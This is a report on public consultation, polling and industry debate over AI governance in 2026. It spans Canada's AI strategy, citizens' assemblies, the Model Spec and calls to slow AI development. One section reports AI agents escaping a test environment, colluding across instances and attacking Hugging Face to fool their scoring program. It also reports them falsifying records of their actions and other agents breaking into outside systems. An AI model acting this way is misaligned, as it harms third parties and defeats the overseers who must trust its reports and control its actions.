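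He is right about regulation. The ministry's section on the experts' views about safety mentions "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined rules, and no one who disagreed. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the ministry who read some of the reports, also saw a split. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* quotes him as finding that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not."

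It is less clear that anybody meant to hide the split. Geist asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to identify the main themes and areas of disagreement in the 32 reports, while the ministry had its models look for common themes. Software used to find what reports have in common will naturally leave out their disagreements, even if nobody intends to hide them. But people still chose those instructions and approved the text.

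The summary describes the public's views more candidly than the experts', stating that respondents were divided between optimism and scepticism, but it doesn't give the size of the two groups. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* tried to estimate this by searching the published answers for keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. The method is crude, because someone who calls worries about privacy overblown still uses the word "privacy". Even so, the near tie is striking because the survey asked much more about growth than about harm.

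Scassa also noticed that respondents call for strict regulation, penalties and liability laws in the body of the summary, but in the conclusion the ministry finds a "general consensus" for certification, independent audits and AI literacy. Without a law behind them, these measures amount to companies regulating themselves. She calls this consensus rather convenient and close to what the government was probably planning anyway. She overlooks that the conclusion does mention strict liability laws, under security. Such laws make a company pay for harm its product causes even if it wasn't careless.

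### What the strategy adopted

The government published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (ISED, 2026) on 4 June 2026. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) described it as "built on extensive national consultations", and Solomon wrote in his introduction that it took exactly the approach Canadians had told the government they wanted. The table compares some of the requests in the summary with the strategy.

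| What respondents asked for | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|
| Computing power under Canadian control | A public supercomputer and C$700 million more to help smaller firms pay for computing |
| A public fund to invest in Canadian AI companies | A C$500 million fund that can buy shares in them |
| AI literacy for everyone | Free entry-level training |
| Certification of AI products | A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme |
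| Independent audits | C$50 million for the AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models, but no duty on companies to accept an audit |
| Stronger privacy protection | A promise of new privacy and online safety laws |
| Strict liability laws | A promise to hold those responsible for online harms accountable, but no strict liability |
| Consent and payment for artists | C$50 million to help creators use AI, but no rule on consent or payment |

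BetaKit noted in February that much of the summary echoed what Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney had been advocating before the consultation, including Canadian computing power and better access to capital. The government would probably have acted this way on these subjects without asking, so respondents' apparent success in those rows isn't evidence that they influenced it. The same applies to privacy, since Solomon was already finalising a bill when the summary came out.

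The last two rows are more informative because they cover things respondents wanted that the government had not been promoting. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, the consultation's web page, lists strict liability as a key theme, but the strategy omits it. Artists asked for control over the use of their work but instead got money to use AI themselves. On the published evidence, the consultation had little visible effect on the strategy. Certification is the most likely exception, although Scassa had guessed in advance that the government was moving towards it.

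Laws may still follow, since BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026) reports that Carney promised more information on regulation within weeks. The Canadian Union of Public Employees thought the plan did too little for workers whose jobs AI might change or replace, according to Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy with plans for supercomputer*.

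### Who writes in

The Canadian figures show self-selection. Among participants who named a sector, 35% worked in information technology or cybersecurity and 15% in arts, entertainment and recreation. Only 5% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for 7.6% of participants who gave a location. These figures are incomplete, since only 1,860 of the 11,300 participants named a sector and about 3,100 gave an age or a location.

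Short deadlines make the bias worse. A large company has staff whose job is to answer consultations and who can start immediately, while a small charity may have to wait for its volunteers to meet. Scassa told the Canadian Press that a one-month window "automatically skews the consultation towards big organizations with lots of resources". Longer deadlines help, but they don't fund the work of writing a response. The consultation on the European White Paper stayed open for almost four months, and only 22 trade unions and nine consumer organisations answered, compared with 352 businesses and business associations.

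People without such staff often make up for it through campaigns. A union or an artists' society writes a template, and members add their names and perhaps a paragraph of their own. Officials can count each copy separately or treat them all as one argument. Both methods are defensible, though the first favours the group with the longest mailing list and the second ignores how many people the argument matters to. DSIT sensibly published the number of template replies and left readers to judge.

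Language models will make this harder. Officials can spot 3,000 copies of the same letter, but a campaign, or a company posing as many people, can now ask a model for 3,000 different ones. No one has shown that this happened in Canada, though it would be difficult to show when replies are anonymous. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) reports that an MP on the science committee moved that the ministry hand over the names of everyone who had made a submission, and that the committee put off the decision. Names would help to expose fake submissions, but would also identify real people. Attard-Frost warns that even without names, the published answers contain job descriptions and personal stories that might identify the people who wrote them. Some people have good reason to stay anonymous, such as a nurse who wants to tell the government that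 her hospital's software makes dangerous mistakes.

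## Citizens' panels, opinion surveys and public input to companies' rules

A government that worries about who will respond to an open consultation can use citizens' panels or opinion surveys to choose whom it asks. AI companies have tried similar methods since 2023 to set rules for their models. The organisers still write the questions, and the answers depend a good deal on how they write them.

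### Panels in Britain and Belgium

The campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 people by lot for its People's Panel on AI, which met around the time of Britain's AI summit in November 2023. The panel members went to public events near the summit, questioned experts and wrote recommendations, including one for a global body to govern AI. Ministers hadn't asked for their advice and didn't have to respond to it.

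Belgium held a larger, official panel while it chaired the Council of the European Union. According to Agence Europe (2024), its 60 members were drawn by lot from 16,000 invitations and met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April 2024. They watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, heard from experts and worked in small groups. At the end they voted on each group's "vision" in a full session, where anyone could explain their vote. The panel produced nine messages. The first one listed in *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) was that AI should help workers and not replace them.

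In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, accuse the organisers of using ordinary people's participation to make existing policy look democratic. Members received no opening briefing on what AI is, but they did receive a list of books and films that included works by the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of DeepMind. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, and none from trade unions or digital rights groups. When the organisers thought members had become too critical of AI, they changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion.

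That last decision is hard to defend, because it treats an opinion as a fault in the process. The broader charge that the panel mostly repeated policies that suit large technology companies is less well supported. Petit and Oleart had no second panel that heard different speakers, so they can't show what the members would otherwise have concluded. In their announcement on the Brussels Press Club website (2024), the organisers also admitted to "some distance" between the members' concerns and the EU's AI Act, particularly on deepfakes and the environment.

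The panel came too late to shape the AI Act, which EU negotiators had agreed on in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. The organisers had also asked the panel for broad visions instead of recommendations, so little of what it produced can be compared with later policy.

### Taiwan's assembly and its fraud law

Supporters of citizens' assemblies cite Taiwan's example most hopefully. On 23 March 2024 its government held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. From these they selected people to match the population in gender, age and region, and 447 attended. Participants read arguments for and against each proposal,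 talked in groups of about ten, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after.

Fewer than 1% of people who got a text replied, and the selection couldn't correct for every imbalance. About 88% of participants had been to college. The organisers wanted about 54% to need a computer for work, matching the share among Taiwan's employees, but 93% said they did.

| Share who agreed | Before | After |
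|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| AI has a negative effect on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% |
| Large platforms should disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break information standards until someone has reviewed them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Government should impose large fines for abuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |

After the discussion, the share of participants who saw good in AI and the share who saw harm in it both rose. Support for most rules fell a little, and support for disclosing algorithms fell sharply, presumably because participants had heard the objections. An ordinary survey, with no discussion, would have reported 83% support for disclosure. Some answers were still hard to use. After the discussion, 85% agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for accurate information and 86%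 agreed that the government should, so at least 71% assigned primary responsibility to both.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, later said that more than 85% of the participants were happy with a bundle of policies, that it "became law", and that deepfake investment scams then fell by over 94%. The ministry says only that the results were in line with a fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed. That bill made online platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and required labels on deepfakes of people. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the cabinet was due to review it on 9 May, along with three other pieces of anti-scam legislation. This was less than seven weeks after the assembly, so officials had probably started drafting the bill before anyone voted. The law took effect on 31 July, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024).

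The assembly may well have made the law easier to pass, because a minister facing lobbying from foreign platforms can point to 447 citizens and say that they want labels too. A fall in scams is evidence that the law worked, but it can't show whether the law came from the assembly.

### What people in seven countries prefer

A survey is needed to show what a country thinks, because a panel of 60 or even 447 people is too small and too unusual. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features and researchers work out which features influence their choices.

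Each person chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. A proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, would be written by either governments or technology firms, and would apply either nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random, so somebody might have to choose between safety rules written by firms and innovation rules written by governments. Nobody had to say which feature they cared about, because their choices could show it. If proposals to strengthen safety win more often, whatever their other features, people prefer safety.

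| Choice | Gap, all countries | Clear majority preference | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation | 12 points for safety | Brazil, Britain, Germany, India, South Africa, United States | China (no clear preference) |
| Governments or firms | About 3 points for governments | Britain, China, Germany, United States | Brazil (slightly for firms), India and South Africa (no clear preference) |
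| International or national | About 3 points for international | Brazil, Britain, Germany, India, South Africa | China (for national), United States (no clear preference) |

A gap of 12 points means that safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This slightly understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. Where the aims differed, safety must have won about 60% of the time. By the same calculation, governments won only about 53% of the time against firms, and there was no clear preference between the two in the questions about the workplace.

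Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the rules of the major powers are out of step with what citizens want. This is a fair reading on safety in the United States, where Americans clearly chose safety and their government has put innovation first. The conclusion has weaker support on the question of who should write the rules, where opinion split 53–47. The wording may also have raised support for safety a little, because only the safety option mentioned people. It was to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms", while the other was to strengthen "technological innovation in AI". Lundgren and Tallberg tried to offset this by describing both benefits and risks before each set of questions.

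### American adults and American experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports how 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts answered the same questions in 2024. The adults came from a panel that the Pew Research Center recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The experts were authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, including some on policy and ethics, who chose to reply.

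The experts and the public disagreed most about AI's benefits. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. This was partly because more of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts). The two groups had similar concerns about other dangers. In each group, 55% were very or extremely concerned about biased decisions, and 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were as concerned about inaccurate information. More than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. British adults and AI researchers had also largely agreed about harms and disagreed about benefits.

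Experts also differed among themselves. Among male experts, 63% expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of female experts. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed in three years. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that it was 52% in June 2026, the same as in the summer of 2023. It had risen sharply before that, from 38% in December 2022, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Expectations about jobs have continued to worsen, and 71% of Americans now expect fewer jobs.

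### How a sponsor's wording matters

Organisations that want a particular law often commission polls about it. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute concludes from a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 that most Americans want binding safety rules for advanced AI. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, which Pew has found to be less accurate than randomly recruited panels. The institute published the full questions in *AI Toplines* (2026).

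| What the question contained | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement with no counterargument | A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% |
| A statement with no counterargument | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% | 8% |
| Two options, no arguments | Compulsory safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Arguments from both sides | Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
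| Arguments from both sides | Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |
| Arguments from both sides | Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% |

Support is lower where people read the opponents' arguments. The proposals also differ, so wording can't explain all of the drop, and an off switch is popular however the question is worded. Another statement in the poll told voters that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Because 84% agreed, the institute can say that voters want Congress to act on loss of control. But respondents who doubted the risk and still wanted Congress to look into it had no good way to answer.

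The institute writes that its central questions included the counterargument. The printed wording of the most quoted question, in which respondents preferred safeguards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, doesn't support this. The option with safeguards mentions preventing bioweapons and AI that evades human control, but not cost or slower progress. The option without safeguards makes users solely responsible for illegal acts and includes no reason why anyone might want that.

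Changing the alternative offered in a survey question can affect answers as much as changing the arguments. When voters had to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them with no rules on AI, 57% chose the ban. Only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centres with safeguards and protection for workers.

Industry polls slant the other way. TechNet (2025), an association of technology companies, found that 69% of voters considered a single national standard important "so that AI start-ups and entrepreneurs can compete against bigger companies". The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI, while another 50% wanted states to regulate only until Congress passes a national law. Most of that 50% could also agree with TechNet's statement, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

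People's answers about who should be responsible also depend on how the question is asked. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between government-led and company-led standards, 62% chose government-led and 24% chose company-led. A Fox News poll asked about government and industry separately, and slightly more voters gave a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%).

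Friendly question wording doesn't fully explain the general wish for more regulation, though. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in a nationally representative survey that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that survey respondents found the argument that rules harm innovation fairly convincing but still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation.

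Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A legislator who reads only the first figure will overestimate how much the issue affects votes. Similarly, AI researchers gave extinction a sizeable probability but seldom named it as their main worry.

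### What happens when people hear an argument

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* tests whether a good speaker can change such lightly held opinions, using an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered matching surveys before and after the event.

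Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) didn't change their estimate, a third raised it and 7% lowered it. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it.

Soares and Kestin wrote the study, so the speaker helped measure the effect of his own talk, though they acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. They did not survey a similar audience that heard a sceptic. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. The second survey came straight after the talk, when people may have felt some pressure to agree, and there was no later survey to show whether the change lasted. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing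 the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls with the same wording.

At Harvard, one speaker with a strong thesis moved newcomers towards it, while in Taiwan balanced materials made participants more cautious about most of the proposals. Field's experiment, in which a short passage by Stuart Russell hardly changed AI experts' minds, fits the Harvard result that informed people move least. These results suggest that whoever chooses a panel's speakers has considerable power over members who are new to the subject, as most of the public are.

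### Anthropic's public constitution

AI companies have to decide how their models should behave on questions where people disagree. In 2023 Anthropic, working with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, tried asking the public. Saffron Huang and colleagues describe the method in "Collective Constitutional AI" (2024).

1. The team recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. It looked for people with some familiarity with AI.
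2. It put 21 sample statements about how a chatbot should behave on Polis, an online voting platform. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and could add statements of their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted. The team favoured statements that did well in both groups.
4. It removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest as instructions for choosing between two answers. A wish that AI should be accessible to disabled people, for example, became an instruction to choose the answer most adaptable to them. The final list had 75 principles.
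5. It used the list to train a model. In this kind of training, an AI system compares pairs of answers against a principle, and the model learns to give answers like the ones it prefers.

The third step protects minorities better than a simple count would. Suppose one group contains 80% of the voters and the other 20%. Statement A has the support of 95% of the large group and 40% of the small one, while statement B has 75% in each. A wins a simple vote by 84% to 75%, but Polis multiplies the two groups' levels of support, so B wins by 0.56 to 0.38. The drawback is that controversial values drop out. Participants split over whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so neither position made the list.

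About half of the ideas in the public's list were also in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on balanced information and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

To see what difference this made, the team trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's list. The two did equally well at language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test covering traits such as age, disability and race. A typical question describes an old man and a young man and asks which is bad with computers; the text doesn't say, but a biased model guesses the old man. On contentious subjects, the public's model was also more likely to answer in positive terms where the other refused.

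So public votes can change a model measurably without making it less useful. However, the comparison involved only one pair of models, and the lists differed in many ways, so it is unclear which principles reduced the bias. The team also made many of the decisions in turning the votes into the final list, including what to merge and what to call irrelevant.

The experiment seems to have had a small lasting effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

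### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. In August 2025 it reported on comparing these rules with public opinion. More than 1,000 people in several countries read requests on sensitive subjects, ranked possible answers and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Where the two rankings differed, staff considered whether to change the Model Spec.

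OpenAI found that the people it consulted mostly agreed with its rules. It adopted some changes in the next revision, mostly clarifications. It held off on other requests, including sexual material for adults and political messages tailored to particular audiences, and explained why. Nothing obliges OpenAI to keep the changes in later revisions or to consult the public again.

Ranking answers has one advantage over asking for opinions about rules, because somebody may support "free expression" as a principle and still dislike what it produces in a real conversation. But ranking limits people to answers the company has already thought of, whereas Anthropic's participants could write new statements.

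### Is public input worth having?

The simplest reason to seek public input is that a few employees otherwise decide how a product used by hundreds of millions of people will handle their arguments about religion and politics. Gabriel considered voting as one fair way to choose an AI's values. The public also notices things that experts miss or rank low, as it did with disability in Anthropic's experiment.

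Critics' objection that most people know too little about AI is a good one to asking them how to detect a deceptive model, but not to asking whether a chatbot should present both sides of an argument, which takes judgement more than technical knowledge. On questions between these two, such as whether platforms should disclose their algorithms, Taiwan's experience suggests that people's first answers are unreliable and that an afternoon of discussion can change them. The discussion did not make participants experts, as their quiz scores rose by only about half a question.

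The objection that these consultations aren't binding is harder to answer. Belgium's panel reported after the law had been agreed, and companies can drop a principle whenever they like. A University of Edinburgh article describes a proposal for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, and cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful say in government decisions about AI. A permanent assembly could at least return to a subject and ask what had happened to its last recommendations. It would have more influence if ministers had to respond by a fixed date, and letting members choose some of the topics would make it more independent.

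Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public how a chatbot should behave but not whether to build a more powerful one, a decision they kept for themselves. The AI Policy Institute asked voters a similar question. When the only options were a temporary ban on building more powerful systems and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Support for the ban fell to 21% when the alternative was compulsory safeguards.

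## The dispute over slowing AI development, September to December 2026

Most of the people who asked for a pause in AI development in 2023 did not run the companies that would have had to pause, but in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said that AI should advance more slowly. Much of the debate then shifted from which dangers deserve attention to how fast AI should advance, which divided people who had agreed about the dangers.

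### The summer's incidents

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises their findings. More than 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate had communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. They had been working together to fool the program that scored them, and apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They also got into accounts on four other services, though OpenAI found no sign of wider damage there.

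"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described this motive in 2016 as reward hacking. The agents also falsified some records of their actions, a kind of deception that the paper hardly discussed. The AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn would wait until nobody could stop it, but these agents misbehaved during a test, and investigators could read their messages afterwards. This is only limited comfort, because a system clever enough to wait would leave no such messages.

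Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes both companies' cases. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in early September, and Meta reported an incident of its own. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* notes that an Anthropic model mistook its environment for a simulation, whereas OpenAI's model made no such mistake. An engineer could have prevented Anthropic's accident by checking a connection, but preventing OpenAI's required a model that would leave outsiders' systems alone even when attacking them might raise its score.

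Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation on 9 September. He accused OpenAI of knowing that the agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. METR's assessment can't confirm this, because it mainly covered one week in July and did not establish when OpenAI noticed. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

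### Coxon's resignation

In July, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others had already signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, according to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's later view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

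On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports his complaint that researchers can see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop, and stresses that he did not call the companies' safety work fake. Coxon wanted the companies to coordinate, and suggested that avoiding a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

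Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The 10% figure is a personal judgement, like the estimates in surveys of researchers, but his remark about the plan is stronger evidence because he is well placed to know whether Anthropic has one.

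Joe Benton, a former member of a safety team at Anthropic, described the same dilemma that week. *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him as writing that safety researchers feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in "enormous harm".

### Amodei's plan

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", on which Amodei was lead author, avoided extreme scenarios. Ten years later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) warned of one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason for slowing AI development was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which could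 leave people unable to understand or control them.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that both sides comply.

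Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models.

He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Learning about the risks from that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In 2016 he and his co-authors were more hopeful about what researchers could learn from weak systems. His new argument implies that the most useful time to slow down comes only when models are already capable of serious harm.

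The heads of several rival companies agreed with Amodei. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the essay but said its details still needed work, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed "deliberate pacing" with human oversight, as reported in The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Altman's firmest promise was to admit the evaluators, which might reveal a reason to slow down but wouldn't by itself slow development.

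### What people wanted to slow

People with very different aims called for a slowdown. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes a conference in Washington where the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared alongside Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump. The table compares their proposals with some others.

| Who | What they want | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
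| Coxon | Coordination between companies, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving models | Companies can't build superhuman AI responsibly while racing one another |
| Amodei | More time for safety work, confirmed by outsiders, but no halt to training | Safeguards are falling behind what models can do |
| Sanders | An immediate pause until scientists have set safety rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | AI gives a few rich people power over everyone else |
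| Bannon | A slower pace and a national regulator | Technology companies have too much power, and people may lose their jobs |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Wide access to AI, without rules that delay American models | A few companies controlling AI is the real danger, and delay would help China |

Sanders and Zuckerberg both fear concentrated power but reach opposite conclusions about how fast AI should develop. People who want a slowdown disagree about China. Sanders would negotiate a treaty with it, while Bannon would cut it off from all American AI technology. Amodei wants to attempt coordination but also to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that it can't overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating, which may be harder for AI training than for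 nuclear stockpiles. One proposal is to sell every AI chip with a device that monitors its use, but these devices would take years to spread and would give cheats a reason to hide their chips.

A ban also needs a definition of superintelligence. A summary of the bill that Sanders plans with Representative Greg Casar defines it partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Current models outperform most people at many tasks and fail at others, so someone would have to decide which tasks count.

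### A safety researcher who left over weapons

Alex Turner, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind for two and a half years, is less gloomy about alignment than Hubinger. He told the interviewer Liron Shapira that technical alignment had gone "pretty awesome, super awesome". In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe at 80 to 85% if anyone built artificial general intelligence. He began to reconsider in 2022, after a fellow researcher pointed out what Turner came to see as confusions in the standard arguments. He still thinks companies are developing AI too quickly, but he would not endorse Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt.

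Turner resigned over Google DeepMind's contract with the American military, which he said had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He thinks autonomous weapons start an arms race that makes everybody less secure, and he complained that people known inside Google for caring about ethics had largely failed to act.

Turner's confidence in alignment is consistent with his objection to the contract, because a weapon that always does what its owner intends is aligned with its owner but can still kill people unjustly. Better alignment research would make such a weapon more reliable without making its use more acceptable. Autonomous weapons and surveillance are also among the main concerns of AI ethics researchers, so his resignation doesn't fit the usual division between alignment and AI ethics.

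### Marketing, protection and power

Some people suspected the executives of calling their products dangerous to advertise how powerful they were. That doesn't fit the incidents very well. Reuters reported that OpenAI's officials had kept quiet about another case, in which agents hijacked a German website and used it as a message board (Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*). A company that wanted to advertise its agents' power would have had no reason to hide that. Coxon was also leaving the industry and had no product to promote.

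Some also suspected that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said that companies could slow down without the government's approval and were asking the state to shield them. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should set safety standards for the whole world. Gomez competes with those firms, but his question needs an answer because a standard that costs $50 million to meet would hurt a small company far more than a large one.

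Sacks is right that one company can slow down alone, but it would soon be selling older models than its rivals and would lose customers. If all the companies slowed down together, none would fall behind. Amodei wants a waiver because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages companies from working together on safety. It quotes a leading company as saying it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same.

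Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, accepts that Amodei means what he says. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry design its own rules. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public on 19 November in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026).

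Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the law requires those supervisors to be there. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning a fifth of that, $80,000, for similar work at the next desk would probably soon apply to join the company.

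The Hugging Face assessment supports his point about evaluators' authority more than his point about who pays them. METR took no money from OpenAI and published embarrassing findings. But according to Hawley, OpenAI removed many important details, and the evaluators could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. An evaluator with legal powers could have insisted on keeping the details and questioning the model.

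Some of Anthropic's later actions also count against it. On 16 October Politico published a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the draft was much weaker than the main bill on frontier models and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Under the draft, the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. The draft is more consistent with Karpf's suspicion that Anthropic wants rules it can accept than with Sacks's idea that the company wants the state to hold back its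 rivals.

### What a slowdown offers AI ethics researchers

According to Texas Public Radio's guide, AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, still argue that society should focus on the harms AI already causes. Slowing frontier AI development would not help a job applicant whom biased hiring software has already rejected, but it might reduce the number of new data centres, whose environmental impact also concerns these researchers.

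Gebru and her co-authors insisted in 2023 that accountability lies with the builders of AI systems, not the systems themselves. That principle applies to the incidents of 2026. Describing the Hugging Face attack as the work of a "swarm" makes it easy to forget that people at OpenAI chose to run the test and decided how closely to watch it. Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. That would not require anyone to settle how likely extinction is.

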